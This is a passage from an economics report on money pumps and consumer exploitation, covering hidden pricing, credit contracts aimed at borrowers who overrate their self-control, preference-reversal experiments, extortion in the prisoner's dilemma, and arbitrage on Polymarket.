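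The theorem also depends on trade being free. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson 2004), an earlier version of the paper, found that if trading has a cost, Dutch books become plausible, but only for agents with inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. Suppose each trade in the example costs 0.1 units. The naive consumer pays to move to (2.95, 1.475, 1.475) on day 1, and on day 2 she pays again to move to (1.9, 0.95) for the remaining two days. She ends up with (2.95, 1.9, 0.95), which is less on every day than the (3, 2, 1) she started with. If she had predicted the second trade, she would have preferred to keep her original bundle. Like the tenant who keeps moving between three flats, she loses money to people who have no plan to exploit her.

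### Doing badly without a Dutch book

A consumer can avoid every Dutch book and still regret having access to the market. Laibson changes the starting bundle to (2.5, 2, 1.5), which again totals six units. At one-for-one prices, the naive consumer moves to (3, 1.5, 1.5) on day 1 and ends up with (3, 2, 1). This is not a Dutch book, because her total is unchanged and she has more on day 1. But by her preferences on each day, (3, 2, 1) is worse than the bundle she started with.

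| Ranking used | Score of (2.5, 2, 1.5) | Score of (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 4.33 | 4.24 |
| Day 2 | 2.45 | 2.00 |
| Day 3 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The sophisticated consumer also ends up with (3, 2, 1). She would like to keep her original bundle, but she knows that on day 2 she would trade away part of her day-3 consumption. If she consumed 2.5 units on day 1, she would later divide the other 3.5 into 2.33 and 1.17. By her day-1 ranking, that scores 4.12 and (3, 2, 1) scores 4.24, so she consumes three units immediately.

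No trader profits from this. She could protect herself by buying a contract that bound her to the original bundle, but Laibson lists several obstacles. A real contract would have to allow for events she cannot foresee, and it would work only if nobody were willing to help her undo it. A naive consumer would see no reason to buy one.

### Confusing products

In these examples, consumers know what they are buying and what it costs. When consumers misjudge the products, adding more sellers may not help them much. Laibson describes a market of identical firms in which each consumer estimates every product's value with some random error and buys the one that looks best. Consumers therefore tend to choose products they have overrated, so firms can charge more than their costs.

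How quickly competition reduces this mark-up depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are spread evenly over a fixed range, going from ten firms to 100 cuts the mark-up by 90%. If they follow a bell curve, the same increase cuts it by only 39%, and a million firms would still charge 32% of the ten-firm mark-up.

The firms keep the money, and they only need to know how confused their customers are in general. They have no reason to clear up the confusion, because better-informed customers would be less profitable. Each customer buys only once, so there is no money pump. An agent with consistent preferences could make the same errors.

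### Hidden charges

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why competitors may not expose a firm that hides part of its price. In the paper's example, a Hilton hotel room costs $100 to supply. Naive guests look only at the advertised room price, then spend $20 on parking, telephone calls and other extras that cost the hotel nothing. If every guest is naive, competition pushes the room price down to $80, and each guest pays $100 in total.

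A rival called Transparent could advertise a $100 room with free extras and warn people about Hilton's charges. But a guest who heeds the warning does better by staying at Hilton for $80 and avoiding the extras. She can bring a mobile phone and take taxis, an inconvenience she would pay $10 to avoid, so her total cost is $90. Transparent therefore gains no customers by educating Hilton's guests. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing.

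Now suppose that some guests are sophisticated from the start. A hotel can charge $20 for extras and sell them only to naive guests, or charge $10 and sell them to everyone. The higher price brings in more if over half of the guests are naive, and in that case there is an equilibrium in which hotels hide the charge. With perfect competition, hotels break even at the following prices.

| Naive guests | Room price | Naive guest's total | Sophisticated guest's total, with inconvenience |
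|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $88 | $108 | $98 |
| 80% | $84 | $104 | $94 |
| 100% | $80 | $100 | – |

If all guests are naive, they lose nothing overall, because competition makes the hotels return their income from extras through lower room prices. Naive guests lose when some guests are sophisticated, because they then subsidise them. With 60 naive guests in every 100, the naive guests overpay by $480 in total. The sophisticated guests gain $80, and the other $400 is the cost of the effort they make to avoid the extras. The hotels gain nothing, and even in a less competitive market, the industry's total profit in this model is the same whether or not it hides the charges.

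Hilton only needs to know that enough of its guests are naive, not which ones. It would like to turn away the sophisticated guests, but it usually can't identify them.

Learning can undermine hidden pricing. Suppose every customer faces ten decisions about whether to buy an extra, and naive customers learn to avoid it after eight purchases. The share of naive customers sufficient to sustain hidden prices then rises from 50% to 62.5%. If they learn after five, no share meets Gabaix and Laibson's condition. But learning is limited because new customers arrive, old ones forget, and firms invent new charges.

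A naive guest overlooks a cost, but she does not have cyclic preferences or incoherent prices, so taking advantage of her is a broader kind of exploitation than a money pump. Gabaix and Laibson note that rational consumers would expect a hidden price to be high, and that firms would then choose to reveal their prices. Consistency alone does not give a guest this defence, because she must first realise that there may be a hidden price to look for.

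### Loans to people who overrate their self-control

In *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) return to consumers whose preferences change over time. A borrower takes out a loan in period 0 and repays it in periods 1 and 2. When she signs, she gives the hardship of the two repayments equal weight. In period 1 she will give the second repayment only a fraction of the weight of the first, and a naive borrower overestimates that fraction. Lenders compete, and for simplicity they face an interest rate of zero.

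The following figures are invented but use Heidhues and Kőszegi's formulas. Suppose that repaying x thousand dollars in one period is as bad for the borrower as losing x²/2 thousand dollars of benefit, and that in period 1 she gives the later repayment half weight. A lender who knows this offers her $3,000 and a choice of two repayment plans:

- $1,732 in period 1 and nothing in period 2
- $1,000 in period 1 and $2,000 in period 2.

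When she signs, she expects to choose the first plan. Its hardship is $1,500, so the loan seems worth $1,500 to her. In period 1, the first plan's hardship is still $1,500, but the second plan's now seems to be $500 plus half of $2,000, which is also $1,500. A token discount is therefore enough to make her switch. By her original standards, the second plan's hardship is $2,500, so the loan is worth only $500 to her.

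The lender breaks even on the second plan. It would lose $1,268 if she kept to the first, but it can offer those generous terms because it knows she won't use them.

| Borrower and market | Loan | Period 1 repayment | Period 2 repayment | Lender's profit | Value to the borrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated, competing lenders | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Naive, competing lenders | $3,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $500 |
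| Naive, one lender | $1,500 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,500 | −$1,000 |

Competition helps the naive borrower a great deal because it turns the lender's profit into a larger loan. But it doesn't change the repayment plans, and she still does worse than the sophisticated borrower. Her mistake can be small. If she expects to give the later repayment 51% weight but will actually give it 50%, she gets the same contract as someone who expects to give it full weight.

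Laibson and Yariv's theorem does not apply to her, because the contract stops her from trading with anyone else. If she could refinance freely in period 1, a rival could pay off the $1,732 and let her repay it in payments of $577 and $1,155. Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that a lender can prevent this by charging a fee for refinancing. They add that over a longer period a naive borrower might put off refinancing even if it were free.

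The lender does not need to know whether each borrower is naive, either. Suppose half of all applicants are naive, half are sophisticated, and all describe themselves the same way. By the same formulas, both groups sign a contract for about $2,230. The sophisticated borrowers repay $1,306 and then $723, while the naive ones switch to $810 and then $1,620. The lender loses about $200 on each sophisticated borrower and makes about $200 on each naive one. Borrowers reveal which group they belong to only when they choose a repayment plan. Heidhues and Kőszegi also consider lenders who know neither the borrowers' preferences nor their beliefs. If, roughly, more optimistic borrowers tend to be more naive, each borrower chooses the contract designed for people like her.

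The single lender's contract comes close to a money pump. The borrower makes two choices, each acceptable to her at the time, that leave her worse off, by her original standards, than if she had never borrowed. This case is less clear-cut than Laibson's example because she has the use of $1,500 in the meantime. With competing lenders, she still benefits from the loan, but less than she would with a fixed repayment schedule.

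Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that, when lenders compete, a borrower whose preferences are consistent over time loses nothing by mispredicting them, unlike the hotel guest. A borrower whose preferences change also gets the best available contract if she predicts the change correctly or underestimates her self-control. She loses only if her preferences change and she overestimates her self-control.

Requiring lenders to let borrowers postpone any part of a repayment at zero interest can also limit the damage. In the example, a borrower who expected to give both repayments equal weight would then borrow $2,000 and repay $667 and $1,333. The loan would be worth $889 to her instead of $500. Heidhues and Kőszegi prefer to ban only disproportionate penalties, because a cap on interest can hurt sophisticated borrowers who want a high rate to discourage them from postponing.

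### Buying on one person's experience

Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study buyers who ask one previous buyer of a lottery ticket how it turned out, and buy a ticket if that person did well. Suppose a ticket costs $90 and has a 30% chance of paying $100. It is worth $30 on average, but three in ten prospective buyers will ask a winner, buy a ticket, and lose an average of $60.

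The seller needs to know only that some people make decisions this way. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that the same exploitation can occur in a market, through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. Because the asset yields nothing, any profit some traders make is a loss to others. Their working paper, *Money pumps in the market* (2006), adds that the market limits the size of this exploitation.

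Buyers lose on average, but some win, so this is not a money pump in the strict sense, despite the title. The buyers' mistake is to learn too much from a single case. Consistent beliefs would not necessarily prevent the losses, because an agent could coherently but wrongly believe that either every ticket wins or every ticket loses, and it would follow the same rule.

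## Laboratory experiments that ran money pumps and extortion on people

Since the 1980s, some experimenters have run money pumps on volunteers for real money. They used preference reversal because it is a common inconsistency and easy to detect. A person who shows it chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they rejected.

### From a preference reversal to a money pump

A typical experiment pairs a safe bet, which offers a good chance of a modest prize, with a long shot, which offers a smaller chance of a bigger one. Several experiments used this pair:

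| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Subjects choose one bet from the pair and, in a separate task, state the lowest price at which they would sell each. The experimenter then draws a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the subject sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, she plays it. She can't influence the offer, so overstating her price only risks missing a sale she would have liked.

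Suppose a subject chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) sets out the trades that turn these answers into a money pump. The subject starts with $7.

| Trade | Her cash | What she holds |
|---|---|---|
| Before trading | $7 | No bet |
| The experimenter sells her the long shot for $5 | $2 | Long shot |
| The experimenter gives her the safe bet in exchange for the long shot | $2 | Safe bet |
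| The experimenter buys the safe bet from her for $3 | $5 | No bet |

She has lost $2, and nobody has played a bet.

Most people who reverse do not seem to have cyclic preferences, even though the trades go round in a circle. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) tested this by asking subjects to choose between each bet and a sum of money between the prices they had given the two bets. Braga reports that only 10% of the 620 reversals they could classify this way involved a cycle in the choices. In about two-thirds, the subject took the money over the long shot although she had priced the long shot higher, so her choices were consistent with one another but not with that price.

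Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) first reported preference reversals in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They suggested that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down far enough. The long shot needs the bigger adjustment, so people overprice it more. A reversal is close to the fault that Armendt thinks Dutch books expose, since the subject gives one bet two values depending on how the experimenter asks about it.

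### How common reversals are

In the original experiments, subjects reversed their preferences in more than a third of all cases. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the work in 1979, hoping to discredit it, but found similar results. The table gives reversals as a share of all choices, using Braga's figures.

| Experiment | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
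|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, imaginary money, selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, imaginary money, buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, real money, selling prices | 32.1% | 4.8% |
| Grether and Plott, fixed payment | 29.0% | 5.7% |
| Grether and Plott, real bets | 26.4% | 8.4% |

In 1973, Lichtenstein and Slovic obtained similar results from gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino, so the effect is not confined to students with nothing at stake.

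Researchers disagree about whether real stakes reduce preference reversals. Grether and Plott looked only at people who had chosen the safe bet. Among these people, 56% of choices conflicted with the prices when subjects received a fixed payment, compared with 70% when they played for real, so Grether and Plott concluded that incentives made the phenomenon stronger. In *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, Braga questions both this conclusion and the measure used to reach it. Fewer people chose the safe bet when they played for real, which raised the percentage. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz re-examined existing data in *Preference Reversals* and found that real incentives brought choices and prices closer together. A money pump works on either kind of reversal, so an exploiter would care about the total reversal rate. In Grether and Plott's data, that rate was 34.7% with a fixed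 payment and 34.8% with real bets.

These inconsistencies cost people very little when nobody exploited them. Glenn Harrison analysed a similar experiment by Robert Reilly and put the average cost of inconsistency at 0.64 cents per decision. Each decision had only a one in 18 chance of counting, but the average would still have been only about 12 cents if every decision had counted. Braga replies that Harrison's method misses part of the cost and the true figure could be several times higher. That would still be small compared with the $2 lost to the pump in the example.

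### Running the pump for real money

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, were the first of these experimenters to carry out the trades. Their subjects made six choices and set twelve prices, then repeated both tasks. The experimenters did not tell one group about the money pump, but warned them that they might have to make any trade consistent with their answers. At the end of each run, they put each subject in this group through the three trades once for every pair on which that subject had reversed. Another group did the same tasks without the pump.

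| Group | Reversals per subject, first run | Reversals per subject, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

The experimenter collects the price gap on each reversal, so the gap multiplied by the number of reversals is the amount that a pump could take from the average subject. This amount fell from about $7.90 to $2.80 (64%) in the pumped group and from about $9.10 to $5.70 (37%) in the other group, so practice alone made people less exploitable, and losing money added to the effect. In the second run, after one round of losses, the average subject in the pumped group still reversed on more than one pair in four.

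The warning had no clear effect before the losses began. Warned subjects reversed more often in the first run than unwarned subjects, although their price gaps were smaller.

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990), each of 83 subjects saw one pair of bets at a time, chose between them, and stated a fair price for each. If the choice and the prices conflicted, the subject lost money through one round of a money pump and then faced the same pair again. The subject moved on to the next pair only when the answers were consistent.

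| Pair of bets | Subjects who reversed, out of 83 |
|---|---|
| First | 29 (35%) |
| Second | 16 (19%) |
| Third | 7 (8%) |

The 29 people who reversed on the first pair took an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. The hypothetical calculation earlier in this report assumed four trips around the cycle, which now looks pessimistic for a person who sees the loss within minutes of answering.

### Whether the lesson carries over

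Learning to answer consistently about a single pair of bets shows little, because the subject has just seen exactly which answers cost her money. Chu and Chu's third pair is a better test. By then, 40 people had been through the pump at least once, and only one of them reversed, compared with six of the 43 who had never lost money. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the losses taught people something they could apply to new bets. The second pair is less informative because, although only five of the 29 people who had reversed on the first pair reversed again, some of the others might have answered consistently without any lesson.

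Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001), in *Rationality spillovers*, a working paper published in a journal two years later, tested whether the pump affected quite different decisions. After the pump, subjects faced hypothetical gambles over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. The experimenters did not pump them on these gambles, but the subjects still reversed their preferences less often, mainly by putting lower values on the long shots.

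People can apparently learn this without losing anything. In one version of an experiment in Cherry and Shogren's *Rationality Crossovers* (2007), the experimenters taught subjects about money pumps only through hypothetical examples, and the effects were similar. Both the real and the hypothetical lessons also tended to lower the values that people later put on unlikely prizes in tasks that involved no preference reversal.

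It is unclear whether these people had become more consistent or merely warier of long shots. Reversals mostly come from overpricing the long shot, so anyone who lowers her price for it enough will stop reversing, whatever else is wrong with her preferences. The wariness could still be useful. Someone who pays $5 for the long shot in the first table loses an average of $1.15 on that single purchase, without any money pump. But if she lowers her price to $2.90, her answers will be consistent and a buyer can still gain an average of 95 cents by buying it from her.

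### What the experimenter supplies

Chu and Chu's subjects knew beforehand that the experimenter could hold them to any transaction that fitted their stated choices and prices. Even a subject who recognised the money pump after the first trade could not refuse the second. This rule removed nearly all the defences described earlier, such as turning down a losing package of trades or sticking to a plan.

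The compulsion also hides a difference between buying and selling. A subject who says she would not sell the long shot for less than $5 may not be willing to pay $5 for it, since people usually demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Berg and his co-authors were aware of the problem. In some sessions they asked for prices in a way that did not give subjects conflicting instructions, and the results were basically the same.

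The experimenter also meets every condition that an exploiter outside the laboratory would have to meet. He knows the subject's choices and prices because he asked for them, he owns both bets, and he plans to carry out the trades. The subject's loss then follows arithmetically from the answers. The experiments therefore show how many people give answers that someone could exploit with a money pump, and how quickly they stop once it costs them money, but not how often people lose money this way in ordinary life.

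Even the second finding should be interpreted cautiously. Chu and Chu's subjects never played the bets, so their preferences between them did not affect their earnings. A subject could keep her money by pricing both bets the same, without changing her mind about either.

### Markets that leave reversals alone

If people learn consistency from losing money, they might also learn it from markets. James Cox and Grether reported some support for this in 1996. Their subjects sold bets in repeated auctions, where the lowest bidder sold the bet at the second-lowest price. Of the subjects who chose the safe bet, 75% put a higher price on the long shot in the first auction, but only 28% did by the fifth. Braga notes, however, that their bids followed the last market price. That price comes from the low end of the bids in this kind of auction, so subjects may have lowered their price for the long shot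 just by copying it.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, ran a test that removed this bias. They divided 175 students at the University of East Anglia into groups of five or seven, and each group traded at the median of its members' prices. The long shot offered a 19% chance of £18, and the safe bet an 81% chance of £4. Subjects bought and sold each bet in six-round auctions and then chose between the two, but nobody ran a money pump on them.

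| Prices used | Reversals in round 1 | Reversals in round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices | 59 of 175 | 61 of 175 |
| Buying prices | 49 of 175 | 53 of 175 |

Six rounds of trading did not reduce the number of people with exploitable answers. The pattern changed a little for selling prices, where the usual kind of reversal fell from 49 cases to 42 and the opposite kind rose from 10 to 19. The change matters to researchers who regard only the imbalance between the two kinds as a challenge to economic theory, because random mistakes could produce the rest, but an exploiter can profit from both kinds.

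The same auctions did reduce another inconsistency. In the first round, people asked on average £1.46 more to sell the long shot than they would pay for it. By the sixth, the difference was £0.53. Loomes and his co-authors suggest that markets correct mistakes about how the market works, such as asking for more than one would really accept in the hope of a better deal. A subject who does this may see that she has missed a sale at a price she would have liked. But she learns only the price and whether she has traded, so she can't tell from the auction that her price for the long shot conflicts with a choice she would make between the bets.

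One weakness of this experiment is that subjects made the choice only once, so they had no chance to bring their choices into line with their prices. Loomes and colleagues doubt that repetition would have reduced reversals, because people who made long series of choices in other experiments became more cautious, and choosing the safe bet more often would have produced more reversals.

Their data also give a rough idea of how much money a pump could take from people who were free to refuse. Whoever ran the pump would have to sell them the long shot at a price they would pay and buy the safe bet from them at a price they would accept.

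| Average over all 175 subjects | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Most they would pay for the long shot | £3.93 | £3.61 |
| Least they would accept for the safe bet | £3.49 | £3.15 |
| Difference | £0.44 | £0.46 |

A compulsory pump can use selling prices for both bets, which would make the difference £1.90 in the first round and £0.99 in the last. A voluntary pump would collect much less, though trading experience would not have reduced the amount. These averages are only suggestive because they include the 99 people who chose the long shot and would have refused to swap it for the safe bet.

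Peter Bohm found far fewer reversals when people made real, more familiar decisions. In one of his experiments, 26 students who wanted to buy a used car chose between an old Volvo and an old Opel and bid for both. None of them bid more for the car they had rejected. Braga doubts that we can learn much about gambling from this, because it is hard to treat a Volvo as a safe bet and an Opel as a long shot, and because the students had five days to think.

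In Bohm's other experiment, people chose between 1,000 Swedish kronor in three months and 1,200 in 15 months. When the payments were imaginary, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment put a higher price on the later one. Among finance students bidding for real payments, only 15% did. Braga points out that either the real money or the training in finance could explain the difference.

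### Refusing the offer

Loomes and colleagues think that the pump experiments say little about everyday markets. Clearly losing money within minutes of a mistake will make anyone more careful, but ordinary shoppers rarely get such immediate feedback. Professional traders profit from inconsistent prices, and consumers feel the effects only indirectly. They argue that transparent money pumping is usually found only in confidence tricks. They suggest that people resist these tricks more by following simple rules, such as not responding to unsolicited offers on the doorstep or by e-mail, than by making their preferences consistent.

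They did not test this, but it is plausible. Someone who never buys at the door doesn't need to know whether her preferences contain a cycle. Unlike formal immunity, the rule also protects her from a seller who lies about the goods. But it makes her miss some good offers, and it doesn't protect her when she approaches the seller herself, as the guests in Gabaix and Laibson's hotel do.

The subjects in the pump experiments could not use a rule like this once they had agreed to take part.

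### People facing an extortionate partner

Other experiments have tested how people respond to someone who takes an unfair share without exploiting any inconsistency. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against one of four computer programs. The instructions did not reveal that the partner was a program or how long the game would last.

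The payoffs were the scores used earlier in this report, with each point worth ten cents, so full cooperation earned each player €0.30 a round. Two of the programs played extortionate strategies of the kind Press and Dyson discovered, and the stronger one enforced a multiple of three, as in the earlier example. The other two were generous strategies, which also gave the student a reason to cooperate but bore more of the shortfall if the pair fell short of full cooperation.

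| Program | Program's average per round | Student's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | €0.192 | About €0.13 |
| Mild extortion | €0.208 | Lower than the program's |
| Mild generosity | €0.235 | Higher than the program's |
| Strong generosity | €0.237 | About €0.28 |

The extortionate programs earned more than their partners, as is mathematically guaranteed. But they earned less than the generous programs, because students cooperated with them in only 34% of rounds, compared with 68% for the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing a generous program.

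Students who refused to cooperate fully with the strongly extortionate program lost money, but the program lost more. A student who cooperated 10% less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. A student who cooperated every time could have expected about 19 cents a round, while the program collected 37. By cooperating less than that, the students who faced this program gave up about six cents a round, or nearly €4 over the whole game, and reduced its earnings by about 18 cents a round.

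The students may not have had time to learn that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe and his co-authors think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar financial rewards for cooperating. More than half of the students said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. But they could also have resisted extortion without recognising it. Across the experiment, they cooperated 81% of the time after their partner had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. Extortionate programs defect more than generous ones, so anyone who responds this way will cooperate with them less.

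Resisting at a cost to oneself is no more inconsistent than refusing an insulting share in the ultimatum game. But resisting could not win the students better terms, because the program never changed its strategy. A human extortioner who noticed the results would have had reason to be more generous.

D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort one another but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In other games, their attempts made cooperation collapse. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes a 49-round game in which extortionate players earned less than generous ones until the experimenters added a €10 bonus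 for competitive success. The extortioners' partners resisted at their own expense, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative.

Extortion can also be profitable when one side has more power. In one version of the game in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the stronger players could have their partners replaced, and 13 of the 29 stronger players used extortion. They earned an average of 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for the other 16. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents, six cents less than they would have received from a stronger player who did not extort.

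## Real purchases, bets, contracts and frauds

The subjects in the pump experiments had agreed in advance to carry out whatever trades followed from their answers, but people outside the laboratory can refuse to trade. Records of real purchases, bets, contracts and frauds show whether anyone makes money from people's inconsistency when they are free to refuse, and how people take advantage of each other by other means.

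### What a trader could take from a grocery bill

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) looks for inconsistencies in supermarket purchases that a trader could exploit. Its money pump index is the share of a shopper's spending that the trader could extract.

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, give a simple example with two goods and two periods.

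| | Prices of the two goods | Units she buys | Cost | Cost of her other basket at these prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | $1 and $2 | 1 and 2 | $5 | $4 |
| Period 2 | $2 and $1 | 2 and 1 | $5 | $4 |

In period 1 the shopper could have bought the second basket and kept a dollar, but she bought the first. In period 2 she bought the second basket, though the first was now a dollar cheaper. A trader who knows this and has the first basket in stock can sell it to her for $5 in period 1 and buy the second basket for $4. In period 2 he sells her the second basket for $5 and buys the first for $4. He ends up with the same stock and $2 more. The shopper spent $10 over the two periods, so the index is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%.

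A cycle can include more than two baskets. If xₖ is the basket she bought at prices pₖ, and xₖ₊₁ is the next basket in the cycle (the last is followed by the first), the index is

Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) ÷ Σ pₖ·xₖ

The numerator of the index adds up, over a cycle of purchases, what each basket cost minus what the next would have cost at the same prices. The index applies only to cycles in which the next basket would never have cost more than the one the shopper bought, and at least once would have cost less. A shopper who has stable preferences and always buys the best basket she can afford never produces such a cycle. Economists call the condition that no such cycles occur the generalised axiom of revealed preference.

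Echenique and colleagues applied the index to 494 households that shopped at four stores in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped each household's food purchases by brand and by four-week period, which gave each household 26 baskets and 325 pairs of baskets to compare. They found at least one exploitable cycle in the purchases of 396 households, or 80%. The index averaged about 6%, which comes to $12.80 on the average monthly food bill of $213.

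Even that overstates how much a trader could have made, because exploitable purchases were rare. The median household had two inconsistent pairs out of 325. If each pair covers two months and yields 6% of the spending in both, two pairs would bring in about $51 over two years, or roughly 1% of the household's food spending.

Some of the inconsistency may not be real. The data record shelf prices, but shoppers sometimes used coupons and paid less. Echenique and colleagues found that pricing errors as large as the typical coupon could account for all the violations. Their test is biased towards this conclusion, but even with errors a fifth as large, it rejected this explanation in only about 5% of cases.

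They also simulated households that divided their budgets at random, and on average only three or four out of 494 violated the axiom. Real households were far more likely than simulated ones to have an exploitable cycle. Echenique and colleagues therefore distrust random behaviour as a benchmark, because it can look nearly rational. This result is also a reason to pay more attention to the size of the violations than to the number of violators. The index was higher for older, poorer, less educated and smaller households.

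Nobody collected any of this money. Echenique and colleagues call their arbitrager "a fictional character", and a real one would have struggled. In the two-period example, he has to buy the second basket in period 1, before the shopper has shown any interest in it, so he needs to predict both her choices and next month's prices. He also has to store the food and persuade her to buy from him instead of the supermarket.

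Computing power was a problem for the index, although it would not be his main problem. With 26 baskets there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those of up to four baskets. In a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) proved that the mean and median index are computationally hard. They proposed using the largest or smallest index among a household's violations, which a computer can find efficiently.

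A trader would care about the most money he could make in total, not about any of these averages. Lanier and colleagues show how to find the most profitable combination of trades efficiently. In one of their examples, a shopper's purchases contain three pumps worth $4, $5 and $4. The $5 pump shares baskets with the other two, so the trader makes more by running only the two $4 pumps. In another example, a small change removes the two smaller of a shopper's four violations, which raises the average from $1.50 to $2. The most a trader could make stays at $2.

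Lanier and colleagues also show that a shopper can be open to a money pump without being inconsistent in any ordinary sense. Suppose she buys one unit of each of two festive foods when both cost $1, then two units of each in the festive season, when both cost $2. A trader could buy the larger basket early for $4 and sell it to her later for $8. He would lose $2 in the first period and gain $4 in the second, for a profit of $2. But she may just want more of these foods at that time of year. A shop that stocked up before the holidays would make money the same way, and few people would say it had exploited her irrationality. Lanier and colleagues therefore define a constrained pump in which the trader may not lose money in any round. Only shoppers who violate the axiom are open to that version.

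Their main theorem shows that this measure, the most a trader could extract, also equals the least the shopper must have overspent, assuming she values a basket equally in every period and can move money between periods. The shopper in the first example could have bought the same two baskets in the opposite order for $8 instead of $10. If she doesn't mind which she has first, she wasted $2 even though no trader exploited her.

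### Inconsistent prices on a prediction market

Traders make money from inconsistent prices on betting markets. On Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market, people trade YES tokens that pay $1 if an event happens and NO tokens that pay $1 if it doesn't. If an election has three candidates, exactly one of the three YES tokens will pay. Anyone who buys all three for $0.95 in total is certain to make $0.05. This is arbitrage, and it works like the Dutch book in the rain example, except that the prices come from many people instead of one.

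Each of those people could have consistent beliefs. Suppose one trader thinks candidate A has a 30% chance and sells the YES token for $0.31. Another gives B a 29% chance and sells at $0.30, and a third gives C a 33% chance and sells at $0.34. Each expects to make a cent, but together they take in $0.95 and will pay out $1 whoever wins. They are exploitable only as a group, like the married couple in Rabinowicz's example, so making each of them formally immune would not remove the $0.05 gap.

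*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) examined 86 million bids on Polymarket events that ended between April 2024 and April 2025, and estimated that traders had made a total profit of $39.6 million this way.

| What the trader combined | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| YES and NO on the same outcome | $10.6 million |
| Different outcomes of one event | $29.0 million |
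| Outcomes of two related events | $0.1 million |

The most successful account made $2.0 million in about 4,000 transactions, and the top ten made $8.2 million between them. Several traded so often that they were probably automated.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as arbitrage. Saguillo and colleagues included purchases that the same account made up to about an hour apart. Someone who buys YES at $0.40, then buys NO at $0.45 after good news has lowered the price of NO, has locked in a profit of $0.15. But he took a risk between the two purchases, because the news could have been bad. Saguillo and colleagues also included trades that left out very unlikely outcomes, and added an estimate of what the missing tokens would have cost.

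Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes used stricter criteria in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (2026). They counted trades only if the trader completed a full set of tokens within ten minutes, or bought tokens about ten seconds before using a Polymarket tool that converts one set into another. Over the same year they found $291,424 in arbitrage, about a hundredth of the $29.0 million that Saguillo and colleagues attributed to combining outcomes of one event.

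Gebele and colleagues left out trades that combined YES and NO on the same outcome, because they doubt such opportunities are real. Polymarket automatically shows an offer to buy YES at $0.40 as an offer to sell NO at $0.60, so the two sets of prices should always agree. In 308 million messages from one week in May 2026, the prices disagreed only 20 times, apparently because of glitches in the data feed. If the platform worked equally well in 2024, much of the $10.6 million came from purchases made at different moments, which involved some risk.

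### Why exploiters turn up here

Prediction markets remove most of the obstacles that protect ordinary people from money pumps. Prices are public, so an exploiter doesn't have to discover anyone's preferences. He can search thousands of markets with a program, and Polymarket charged no fee per trade during the period Saguillo and colleagues studied. A standing order commits whoever placed it to trade with the first person who accepts, so the exploiter doesn't have to persuade anyone either.

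As a result, exploiters compete with one another, and the simplest opportunities have nearly disappeared. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) examined 75 million price snapshots from 173 basketball games in February and March 2026 and found only seven usable opportunities to profit by buying or selling both sides of a single bet. These lasted a median of 3.6 seconds, about as long as it took to collect one round of prices. A trader who put no more than $100 into each would have made $210 in total, most of it from a single game.

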